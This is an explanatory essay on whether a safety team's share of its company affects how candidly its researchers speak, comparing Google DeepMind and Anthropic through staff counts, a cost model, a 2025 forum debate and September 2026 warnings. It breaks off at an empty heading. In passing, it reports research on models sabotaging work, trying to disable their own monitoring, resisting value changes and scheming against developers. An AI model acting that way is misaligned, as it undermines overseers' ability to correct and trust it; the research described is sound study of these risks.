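# Does a safety team's share of its company affect how candid it is?

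## The question, and what "candid" and "share" mean

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidental failure or behavior their developers never intended. Much of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, where researchers see test results and hear arguments that outsiders do not. They also receive a salary, and usually shares, from a business whose product some of them think is dangerous. Governments, investors and the public therefore have reason to care how frankly these researchers speak.

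Safety teams' places in their companies vary a great deal. Google's safety researchers are an embedded safety team, a small group in a very large firm whose business and reputation rest mostly on other things. Anthropic is a safety-branded lab, one that has built its public identity on a claim to take safety seriously. One hypothesis is that the embedded team speaks more freely. Hardly anyone would read a Google researcher's gloomy forecast as Google's official view, and the company's advertising business would continue as before. Investors and ministers may treat the same forecast from an Anthropic researcher as news about Anthropic, so the researcher has a reason to be careful. The argument depends on attribution, the degree to which outsiders take an employee's statement as the company's own position.

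The opposite hypothesis, that a larger share makes a safety team more candid, is about as plausible. A company that recruits people for their worry about AI, and tells its customers so, would find it hard to punish them for voicing that worry, whereas a few dozen researchers in an enormous firm depend on managers who could do without them. Share may also make little difference, with contracts and publication rules explaining any gap in candor. No published study seems to have tested any of this directly. The evidence is comparative and mostly indirect, and it could support almost any answer if either "candid" or "share" were used loosely.

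### The companies and their safety teams

Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind began as an independent London firm, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). Google DeepMind describes the result as a single team under its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-run future, is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

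In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list two years of such a team's work. The researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs of bad intent. They set traps built from real situations to see whether a model would sabotage its work, and they study the network's inner activity for clues to why it behaved as it did. They also helped write the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules on which dangerous abilities call for which protections. Some of this work is published in papers, and Shah and Farquhar say that more and more of it is used in Google's products.

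OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 with a mission to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. It has since become a large consumer business, which puts it somewhere between the other two companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded in 2021. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

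Meta and Microsoft are also examples of the large firm. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and both employ people to work on AI risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that all three specialist laboratories were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks. A company can maintain a safety brand or let it fade, so its founding motives don't determine whether it still has one.

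### What makes a statement candid

In this comparison, candour means saying what one believes about a risk, specifically and under one's own name, when it may hurt the employer. This definition gives five tests.

1. The statement goes against the employer's interest. It could cost the company customers, investors, recruits or a regulator's goodwill.
2. It is specific. The speaker names a system, a test result, a decision or a probability, so that somebody could show the claim to be wrong.
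3. The speaker signs it.
4. The speaker still works there. Someone who has left may still hold shares and owe the company silence on some points, but no longer has a job to lose.
5. It matches what the speaker says in private. Outsiders can seldom check this, except when private messages come to light or when a person resigns and then says a good deal more than before.

Few statements pass all five tests. The first matters most for comparing companies, because remarks that do not harm an employer reveal little about whether its staff could make harmful ones. None of the tests measures whether the speaker is right, so a researcher can be fully candid and still be mistaken.

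Three invented cases show how the tests apply. In the first, a researcher at the company publishes a sincere, signed essay warning that the company's next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks. The essay fails the first test, or at best half passes, because a customer could read it as a boast about a powerful product and an investor might well be pleased by it. If the author adds that the company's safeguards failed in three of twenty trials last month and that managers set the release date anyway, the essay passes, even if its tone stays the same.

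So candour differs from alarm. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a personal estimate of the risk of human extinction in September 2026, how candid he was depended on how much the statement was likely to harm Anthropic, not on the size of the number. Dull admissions can also be candid in a small way. Shah and Farquhar report that their team tried sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, on a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. They add that projects for testing whether a model is misaligned tend to be either important or feasible, but rarely both. Their account is specific and signed, and it concedes that a favoured line of research disappointed. But it does Google very little harm, so it is less candid than a comparable admission about a product on sale.

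In the second case a newspaper quotes "a safety researcher at a large AI company" who complains that managers cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to two. The quotation is specific and damaging, and it probably matches what the researcher tells friends. It fails only the third test, but that failure is serious because readers cannot judge what the speaker was in a position to know, or whether the speaker has a grudge. The same goes for leaking, which is passing confidential facts or documents to outsiders without permission. A leaker may be accurate and take a large personal risk. But a company that produces many anonymous complaints and few signed ones probably has frank employees who do not feel free to speak, and it would be odd to call the company candid because of them.

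The third case is a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Suppose the card reports that the model tried to switch off its own monitoring in 8% of trials. This is specific and looks bad, but it is company transparency because the company is the speaker. Managers and lawyers have approved the sentence, customers and regulators may expect it, and the company may gain credit for its openness. A researcher may have fought for weeks to keep the figure in, but an outsider can't tell. If one of the card's named contributors wrote separately that the result should have stopped the release, that would be individual candour.

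Even transparency can be hard to judge, as Anthropic's filing shows. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the section on risks fills about 94 of more than 300 pages. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, had the impression that the company wanted every investor to know its product posed existential risks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing line by line and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly, avoided naming who would cause it, and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both readings are about what a corporation and its lawyers chose to disclose under securities law, and neither bears directly on what an Anthropic researcher may say on an ordinary day.

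Counting papers does not help much either. Delaney and colleagues collected every paper on safe AI development that they could find from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, 80 in all. Of these, 39% dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training and 24% with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Only one involved deliberately creating examples of AI deception or similar behaviour in order to study it. Delaney and colleagues warn that the count leaves out whatever the companies chose not to publish. They also note that safety work can improve a company's reputation and make its models more useful, so a firm may publish a great deal of it out of self-interest. According to Shah and Farquhar, most of the Google DeepMind team's work on protections against misuse stays unpublished. A long list of papers shows that a team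 is productive and that its employer lets it publish, but not whether the team has said what its employer would least like to read.

### Three ways to measure share

Safety share is how much of a company its safety work makes up. One can measure it by staff, computing power or public image, and the choice changes how companies rank.

Share of staff seems the easiest kind of share to measure. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, Olson (2026) remarked that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives the underlying tally of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. OpenAI accounts for roughly 200 of them and xAI for two or three.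 Mentat also notes that the tally doesn't define "safety", so it may count alignment researchers together with people who moderate content or write policy.

Subtracting OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 people for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Neither company publishes its own figure. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams could reasonably be counted at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was included, and they had been growing by more than a third a year. Two more years at that pace would give about 55 to 90. Taking 30 to 90 as the range for Google DeepMind leaves Anthropic with 80 to 140. This estimate is rough and relies on a columnist's tally, and Anthropic might well dispute it.

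The total employee counts also need care. In August, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees. Two months later, Nolan cited a figure of 5,300 for the end of September from the company's filing. The August number was probably out of date when it appeared, and the filing is the better source. Tetley (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

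| Company | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 (Mentat, from Olson's count) | about 4,500 (Tetley) | about 4.4% |
| Anthropic | 80 to 140 (what remains of the count) | 5,300 (Nolan) | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| Google DeepMind, within Alphabet | 30 to 90 (estimate) | well over 100,000 | under 0.1% |

On these numbers, safety staff make up a larger share of OpenAI than of Anthropic, which is not what most people would guess. But the two companies are too close to rank. The safety count dates from March and Anthropic's total from September, and the same 80 to 140 people would be between 3% and 6% of a company of 2,500. If OpenAI has hired as planned without adding safety staff, its own share has fallen to 2.5%. Google's share is far below both when measured against all of Alphabet. The same team is perhaps 1% to 3% of Google DeepMind, a division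 of a few thousand people, which nearly closes the gap. The size of Google's team is also getting harder to state, since Shah and Farquhar write that work on severe risks now involves a huge number of teams across the company.

Computing power may be a better measure of what a company is prepared to give up, because chips running a safety experiment can't be used at the same time for the next product. None of the companies publishes a running breakdown, and one would be hard to interpret because, as Delaney and colleagues observe, there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers began as a safety technique but also makes a chatbot more helpful. A company that counted all of that training as safety could report a large share without changing anything it does. Even a small share can be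 a large amount. Fried puts Anthropic's commitments for computing at almost $650 billion, so one per cent would be more than $6 billion. Google DeepMind's safety team has been short of people more than chips, and a team can be tiny by headcount and still have plenty of computing power.

Safety's share of a company's public image can't be counted, but there is little doubt about how the companies rank. On the first page of its filing, Anthropic ties its legal form to its commitment to AI safety. Alphabet is known for search, advertising and phones, and OpenAI for ChatGPT. Safety is therefore a much larger part of Anthropic's image than of OpenAI's, though Anthropic may have a smaller share of its staff working on safety than OpenAI does.

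The hypothesis about embedded teams is that researchers hold back because outsiders will treat their words as the company's. Testing it requires the third measure, how closely the public associates the company with safety, rather than the team's headcount. Staff share fits the rival hypothesis better because it affects how many like-minded colleagues a worried researcher has and how easily a firm could manage without the team. Anyone who shows that "share" predicts candour would have to specify which of these two measures they mean.

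### The nearest thing to a count

In July 2026, employees of the main Western AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, reproduces the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. The signers warn of a real risk that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means of deliberately slowing AI development.

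GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of names on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Based on the staff totals above, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 7% of OpenAI's and under 0.2% of Google's. At face value, these figures put Anthropic, the safety-branded lab, clearly ahead.

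The statement does badly on the tests, however. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. An employee who signs alongside the boss is not obviously acting against the employer's interest. The request is addressed to a government, and according to the text, competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, a claim that is convenient for all of them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as presenting the same position to investors, that the company will not pace itself unless the industry does. The statement also contains no facts about any particular company or model.

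The signers did not come mainly from safety teams either. Google had 191 signers, at least twice the largest estimate of its core safety team, and Anthropic's signers include a recruiter and an account executive. The list is therefore better evidence of how whole workforces feel than of how safety researchers do. The most informative figure may be that 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously even though their own leaders had signed by name at the top of the list.

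### What else differs between the companies

Even a good count of candid statements would not show that share affects candor, because these companies differ in many other ways, including age and country. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and for most of the time since has been part of a corporation with settled rules on what staff may publish, while Anthropic is five years old and has grown so fast that many of its employees must be recent arrivals. DeepMind also developed in London, and British and American law treat employees' speech differently.

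Money may matter more than either. A Google researcher holds shares in a company whose share price barely moves on AI safety news. At a younger company, the same researcher's wealth may depend on one product and one stock-market listing. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found from company accounts that OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, mostly in salaries and share awards. Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a listing that press reports valued at $1.5 trillion or more. Employees with that much at stake might stay quiet even if nobody asked them to. Wealth might also make them more candid, since people who are already rich can afford to lose a job. Either effect would look like an effect of safety share, because the safety-branded lab is also the one about to list.

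The companies also differ in who controls them. Anthropic's seven cofounders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so its tolerance for dissent depends heavily on the temperament of a few people. Its employees are to receive a class of stock with votes on limited questions, and Mowshowitz works out that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to Alphabet.

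The hardest difference to control for is who applies for the job. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that many of its employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Fore describes an interview question that asks candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy. A company that selects people this way may have outspoken researchers because it hired outspoken people, who would be much the same at Google. It may also hire people who have learned the right answer, since Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching. Comparing how candid the same researcher is at two of these companies would partly avoid the problem, but few researchers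 have worked at two, and they tend to move just when they have fallen out with the first.

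## The argument that a small team in a large firm can speak more freely

The argument for the embedded team runs in five steps.

1. Few outsiders notice what a small safety team inside a very large firm says.
2. Those who do notice do not take it for company policy.
3. The firm earns its money from products that people buy for reasons other than its safety image.
4. Nothing the researcher says is therefore likely to move the value of the researcher's own shares.
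5. Speaking frankly costs this researcher less than it would cost someone at a safety-branded lab, so the embedded team will do more of it.

Steps 1 to 4 concern people outside the company, such as investors, journalists and ministers. The conclusion also depends on people inside it, because managers can punish a remark that investors ignore. Most of the serious objections concern the people inside.

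### Who notices, and what they make of it

Few outsiders probably follow Google's safety researchers, because the team is tiny compared with a parent company whose search engine, phones and court cases get far more news coverage. A researcher there can publish a pessimistic essay that hardly anyone but other researchers will read.

But the same obscurity makes the team easier to silence. If no reporter follows a researcher's work, none will ask why the interviews stopped or why a critical paragraph was cut between drafts of a paper. A safety-branded lab would find this harder to do quietly because its best-known researchers have an audience, and a manager who pressured one of them would risk a second, more damaging story about the pressure. Low attention makes it less risky for researchers to speak, but also less risky for the firm to punish them, and the argument doesn't establish which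 effect is larger.

Researchers try to keep their views separate from their company's. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, began a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI risk, by stressing that his opinions were his alone. But the host, Robert Wiblin, had just introduced him by his job title and called him one of the more influential people to come out of the field. A newspaper quoting the interview would keep the title and might well drop the disclaimer. Disclaimers therefore protect senior people less than junior researchers, who are more easily seen as private citizens. Senior people also have more to tell, because they have sat in more of the meetings where managers decide on a release.

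A remark can also harm a company without being mistaken for the company's view. If a Google researcher said that the safeguards on Google's newest model don't work, nobody would take this as Google's position, since Google's spokespeople would be saying the opposite. The remark would hurt because an insider was contradicting the company. Whether a remark is taken as the company's view matters most for forecasts and general opinions, such as the chance of human extinction, where outsiders want to know what "Anthropic thinks". For specific admissions about a product, which count for more as candour, a researcher on a small team in a large firm may have little advantage.

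### Whose money is at stake

Alphabet's main customers are advertisers, and those buying space beside search results have no reason to care what its safety team expects of the next decade. The advertising business is less separate from AI than it was, because Google now sells AI models and puts them into its main products. Still, a bad month for its safety reputation would probably not affect most of its revenue.

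But the people who approve interviews at a firm of that size are unlikely to reason this way. They follow rules that their predecessors probably wrote mostly to prevent other problems, such as competition cases, privacy complaints and leaks before quarterly results. To a lawyer defending a product-liability claim, a researcher's casual remark that nobody really knows how to control these systems looks like an admission, whether or not it affects advertising. Approvers also get blamed for bad headlines but get no credit for frank interviews. The firm may therefore tightly restrict what its researchers say, even though its income barely depends on it.

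The point about the researcher's own shares is harder to dispute, because one remark about AI safety would probably move Alphabet's stock less than an ordinary day's trading does. But losses on shares may be only a small part of what a frank researcher has to fear.

### A simple model of the cost

A formula helps to show how much each part of the argument contributes. Let the expected cost to a researcher of making a statement be

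C = p × a × f × V + d

where p is the chance that outsiders notice the statement, a is the chance that those who notice read it as the company's view, f is the resulting fall in the share price, V is the value of the researcher's own shares, and d is the punishment the researcher can expect from the employer, expressed in money. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument amount to the claim that p, a and f are all small at a large firm, so that the product is tiny. All the figures in this table are invented.

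| | Researcher at a large firm | Researcher at a safety-branded lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of notice (p) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of attribution (a) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fall in share price (f) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Value of own shares (V) | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss on shares | $20 | $15,000 |
| Expected punishment (d) | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Total expected cost | $25,020 | $20,000 |

The embedded-team argument is most persuasive before punishment is counted, when the lab researcher loses 750 times as much money for the same sentence. Adding punishment reverses the order, which requires d to be only $14,980 larger at the big firm. That is a small sum relative to pay at AI companies, and a slightly smaller bonus or a promotion delayed by a few months could outweigh the entire share-price effect.

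The reversal is harder to get than it looks, though, because managers can punish only what they notice. If they notice a statement as often as outsiders do, an expected punishment of $25,000 at the large firm means a loss of $250,000 each time they notice one, compared with $10,000 at the lab. Google has no obvious reason to punish a remark 25 times as heavily as Anthropic. If both companies instead impose the same $50,000 loss on anyone they catch, the expected punishment is $5,000 at the large firm and $25,000 at the lab. The totals are then $5,020 and $40,000, and the embedded researcher is again much better off.

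But managers and the public notice different things. A press office that has to approve interviews in advance knows about all of them, including those that hardly anybody will hear. When managers are this certain to notice, a punishment of $25,000 per offence is enough to reverse the order. An embedded researcher should therefore be most free to speak in places that need no approval and attract little attention, such as a comment on a specialist forum, and least free on a popular podcast.

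Punishment also depends on what the company stands to lose, which may be unrelated to what the speaker loses. If the large firm is worth $3 trillion (another invented figure), a statement that costs its author an expected $20 in shares costs shareholders as a whole an expected $60 million, which gives managers a reason to discourage it. At a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the same calculation gives $4.5 billion, so managers there have even more reason to discourage frankness. They may hold back only because punishing frank employees would hurt a lab that recruits people on its safety mission.

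A warning can also raise the share price. If investors take it as a boast about the company's technology, a researcher who holds shares gains by speaking.

An unnoticed statement costs little partly because it achieves little. Someone who speaks to inform the public will care about the cost per noticed statement, which is about $250,000 at the large firm and $40,000 at the lab, based on the figures in the table.

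Several motives don't fit into the formula. Some people who have nothing to fear from managers stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others speak out of conscience even when, by the formula, the punishment should deter them. People also misjudge the punishment they would face, and stay quiet because of the one they imagine. The most important omission is probably the wish to keep influence. A researcher who joined a company to make its systems safer may care more about whether senior managers still listen than about any bonus, and no sum of money can properly represent the loss of that influence.

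### The 2025 forum exchange

A public argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives an unusually direct view of how a researcher at Google DeepMind weighs these costs. It began with *Safety researchers should take public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025), which addressed people who had joined AI companies to make them safer and who privately thought the race between those companies was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. Bagiński and Buteau argued that these people should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI. Those with influence should also press their employers to promise not to retaliate, and should say publicly if they couldn't get that promise. They argued that outsiders should praise employees who spoke and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who didn't.

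They reasoned that governments will not agree to stop unless it is common knowledge that experts would support stopping, and that a statement is more believable when the speaker sacrifices something to make it. Buteau added an anonymised dialogue based on many conversations with friends. The friend is afraid of losing face with colleagues and then of losing the job, although in making the statement the friend would ask no more of the employer than of its competitors.

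Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that he would not do as they asked, partly because he disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every lesser plan was doomed. He wrote that people should remember he might simply disagree before concluding that his job had corrupted him. But he would hold back even if he agreed. Either nobody would notice such a statement and it would not matter, or people inside the company would notice and resent the trouble it might cause, and he would lose some of his influence over what the company did.

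His main critic was Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for many years. Soares had just co-written a book arguing that building it would kill everyone. He replied that policymakers look to researchers at the companies to judge whether the danger is real, and that if those researchers all stay quiet to protect their influence, the world will do nothing. Nanda doubted that a few more voices would make much difference when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, was already giving such warnings and the companies' chief executives were not asking for a shutdown. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at these companies could be persuaded to ask for one. Soares thought that if even 12 respected people at one company did so, others there would feel able to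 say more.

Nanda and Soares came closest to agreeing about speech inside the company. Nanda recommended internal memos and company-wide chat channels, where a blunt opinion reaches the people who matter without creating a public-relations problem. Soares accepted that a researcher with no public following probably did more good this way than by making a public statement. He worried about podcasts, because listeners hear cheerful talk about technical progress and conclude that the scientists have things under control.

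Nanda then described how he guessed large companies in general handle permission for interviews, without citing any written Google policy. An employer lets a researcher talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if it trusts the researcher not to say things that a hostile journalist could turn into a headline. Anyone who causes trouble stops getting permission, and going ahead without it is a much bigger offence than posting a provocative tweet that spreads widely. It is hard to cause trouble even once on a podcast, because communications departments often demand the right to edit the recording, and the host wants to be able to invite other people from the same company. Researchers can speak somewhat more freely in technical language, since "self exfiltration" makes a duller headline than a model escaping from a data centre.

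Nanda wrote that within these limits he said only true things, was careful with the more provocative ones, and avoided subjects on which he could not say anything worthwhile. He wrote that audiences should always assume that someone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He was a little sad that people who didn't know this might draw wrong conclusions from his recent interview with 80,000 Hours, but he thought the tradeoff was worth it.

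Soares found this hard to accept. If researchers believed the situation was insane but could keep their jobs and give interviews only by never saying so, it began to feel to him like "misleading the Earth". He thought it would be much better to resign and publicly give that as the reason. He pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose departure from OpenAI had made it easier for others to speak. He wanted researchers to give a friendly aside rather than a two-hour denunciation, saying before or after the technical conversation that stopping would be better. If a company stopped allowing interviews over that, he said, its safety researchers were making something dangerous look respectable and should probably work elsewhere.

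Nanda thought a researcher who made an aside of this kind would probably lose permission to give interviews, perhaps after a warning, but would not be fired. Someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things might be fired, but he was unsure even of that, because firing people is a nuisance, especially in Europe. He thought there was a good chance that no one would notice a remark on an obscure podcast or blog.

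Soares also denied that the media rules showed much about whether Google took safety seriously. In a large, bureaucratic company, the people who handle interview requests are there to protect its image. Nobody expects them to judge whether a danger to the world justifies an exception, and the senior people who could judge it are extremely busy. Soares thought this was quite likely true of Google, and that it gave a researcher who received a warning the opportunity to explain why this subject was different and find out whether senior managers would really stand behind the rule.

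Later in the thread, Nanda said his real fear was that senior figures would come to see safety researchers collectively as "radical troublemakers" and take them less seriously. He was sure this had already happened to some degree, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and after what people took to be an attempted coup there. He expected leaders to prefer that employees kept quiet, even if they wouldn't stop them from speaking, but he did not expect serious retaliation.

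### How the exchange bears on the argument

Nanda's account supports the objection about press offices almost word for word. He writes from inside the kind of firm the argument describes, and the control he reports takes effect before anyone outside hears anything. He never mentions the value of his shares, though this proves little because people seldom volunteer that sort of motive. The drawbacks he does name are lost permission and lost influence, which belong partly to d and partly outside the formula.

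The thread also fits the prediction about where people speak candidly. Nanda wrote all this publicly, in the comments under someone else's post, while working at Google DeepMind. His statement is fairly candid by the tests given earlier, because it is specific about how such companies control interviews and mildly unflattering to his employer. He says he would have been more careful on a podcast.

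Soares has the stronger argument about whether such silence misleads people, at least for general audiences. Nanda's defence works if listeners know the convention and discount what they hear, as other researchers probably do. But a minister or a retired teacher listening to the same interview can't tell which subjects the guest has avoided, and a disclaimer that the views are personal may even suggest that the guest is holding nothing back. Nanda's choice isn't necessarily wrong, since he may be right that his influence inside the company is worth more, but a relaxed, friendly interview with an embedded researcher is poor evidence of candour.

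Nanda's figure of 50 looks low compared with the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following July, but the signers asked for much less than a shutdown.

The thread also has a little comparative evidence, which is mixed. A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, and a weaker version of it at DeepMind, though there was often nothing definite to be afraid of. Comparisons of two firms by the same person are hard to find, and this one favours the large firm, but it is one person's memory, and OpenAI is not the safety-branded lab.

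Other comments favour Anthropic. One of its employees wrote that the world's approach to AI was incredibly reckless and that a moratorium of several decades on making AI more capable would be a substantial improvement, a view held with about 70% confidence. The employee works on making Anthropic's models more capable and considered the resulting acceleration a downside of the job. The employee added that saying such things did not carry much of a social penalty inside Anthropic, though it might well at other companies. Soares also suggested that a researcher who wanted to speak plainly could move to Anthropic, since Evan Hubinger apparently spoke plainly and still worked there. Both remarks are the opposite of what one would expect if the embedded-team argument were right, though neither proves that Anthropic tolerates damaging disclosures about its own products.

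One part of the case for large firms may still hold, though it has little to do with share of staff or image. Nanda thought rash dismissals were more likely at companies that are less bureaucratic and more top-down, and gave OpenAI as his example. In a commentary listed in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Wiblin reports that OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered somewhere between weak and nonexistent. Slow procedures may have protected Google's researchers from rash dismissals, but they have not made those researchers free to speak. Wiblin also reports that Google DeepMind has staff sign contracts that bar them from criticising Google for life.

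### What Google DeepMind's people say on the record

People at Google seem to face few consequences for talking about catastrophe in general terms. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. When Fortune (2026) asked how likely she thought that outcome was, she answered, "It's not zero." Outsiders have good reason to treat an executive's words as close to the company's own, but her answer is compatible with almost any probability, so it is nearly impossible to disprove and can hardly hurt Google.

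Researchers further down can be more concrete about the kind of danger they work on. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has a profile on its website for prospective trainees, *Mary Phuong*, of a researcher on a Google DeepMind team named after loss of control. According to the profile, she helps make sure that models used inside the company could not cause severe harm or commit sabotage "even if they wanted to". She previously tested models for stealth and for awareness of their own situation, which a model would need to scheme against its developers. This openness fits what Nanda said in 2025, that he and his colleagues could say a fair amount about the risks being real. The profile doesn't name any Google model that has failed such a test, and it would be much harder to get that past a press office.

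Shah's interview, recorded in December 2025, is the longest of these statements and shows the limits of judging candour by how freely someone talks. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah expects people to see problems coming. He grants some risk at the point where AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, but thinks researchers can already make progress on underlying problems such as supervising systems more capable than people. He is also sceptical of a well-known Anthropic experiment in which a model appeared to resist having its values changed, because preserving those values was arguably what its training had taught it to do. Wiblin pushed back on the optimism, and Shah discussed what would change his mind. His views are specific, and there is no reason to doubt that he holds them. But Google's press office would be unlikely to object to an optimistic forecast or a sceptical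 reading of a competitor's result.

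## What follows when a safety-branded lab's staff speak

The embedded-team argument implies that Anthropic's researchers have something to lose by issuing warnings, and that this keeps them quiet. The first claim can be true without the second. Evidence on both comes from the autumn of 2026, when two senior Anthropic researchers said under their own names that AI might kill everyone, three months after the company began the paperwork to sell shares to the public.

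### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, so he was not on a safety team. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as responsible.

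His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that racing would make it cut corners later. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

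Two people who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI systems, said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

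Both men signed their posts and kept working at the company, and they chose a moment when the posts could have done it great harm. The 10% figure, which got most of the headlines, is the weakest part by the tests for candour, because nobody can show it to be wrong soon enough to be useful. The admission that there is no plan is much stronger, because Anthropic could refute it by publishing one, and the head of alignment science would know whether one exists.

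Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). In its reply, Anthropic neither endorsed nor contradicted its researchers. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks", had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and favoured a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases. City AM also reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about AI systems that help to build their own successors. This qualification matters in judging whether he had damaged the product, because Anthropic's customers were buying current models.

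Outsiders took Hubinger's words as the company's. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* summarises the post as a warning that the company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger partly invited this by writing "we" about the belief, but he wrote "I personally" about the number, and the decade was part of his own estimate. Marks, who opened with a disclaimer and gave no percentage, seems to have got much less coverage.

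Neither man appears to have suffered for it. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower race and announced that outside evaluators would get permanent access to the company. Such access probably takes longer than four days to arrange, so the posts may not have caused it. But the essay made Hubinger's view look much less like dissent. Later that month Hubinger posted again, quoting Amodei's essay on how development was becoming too fast to keep safe. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead. There seem to be no reports of a penalty for Marks either, although a private reprimand, or the quiet loss of influence that Neel Nanda feared at Google,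 would not make the news.

### The reaction in Washington

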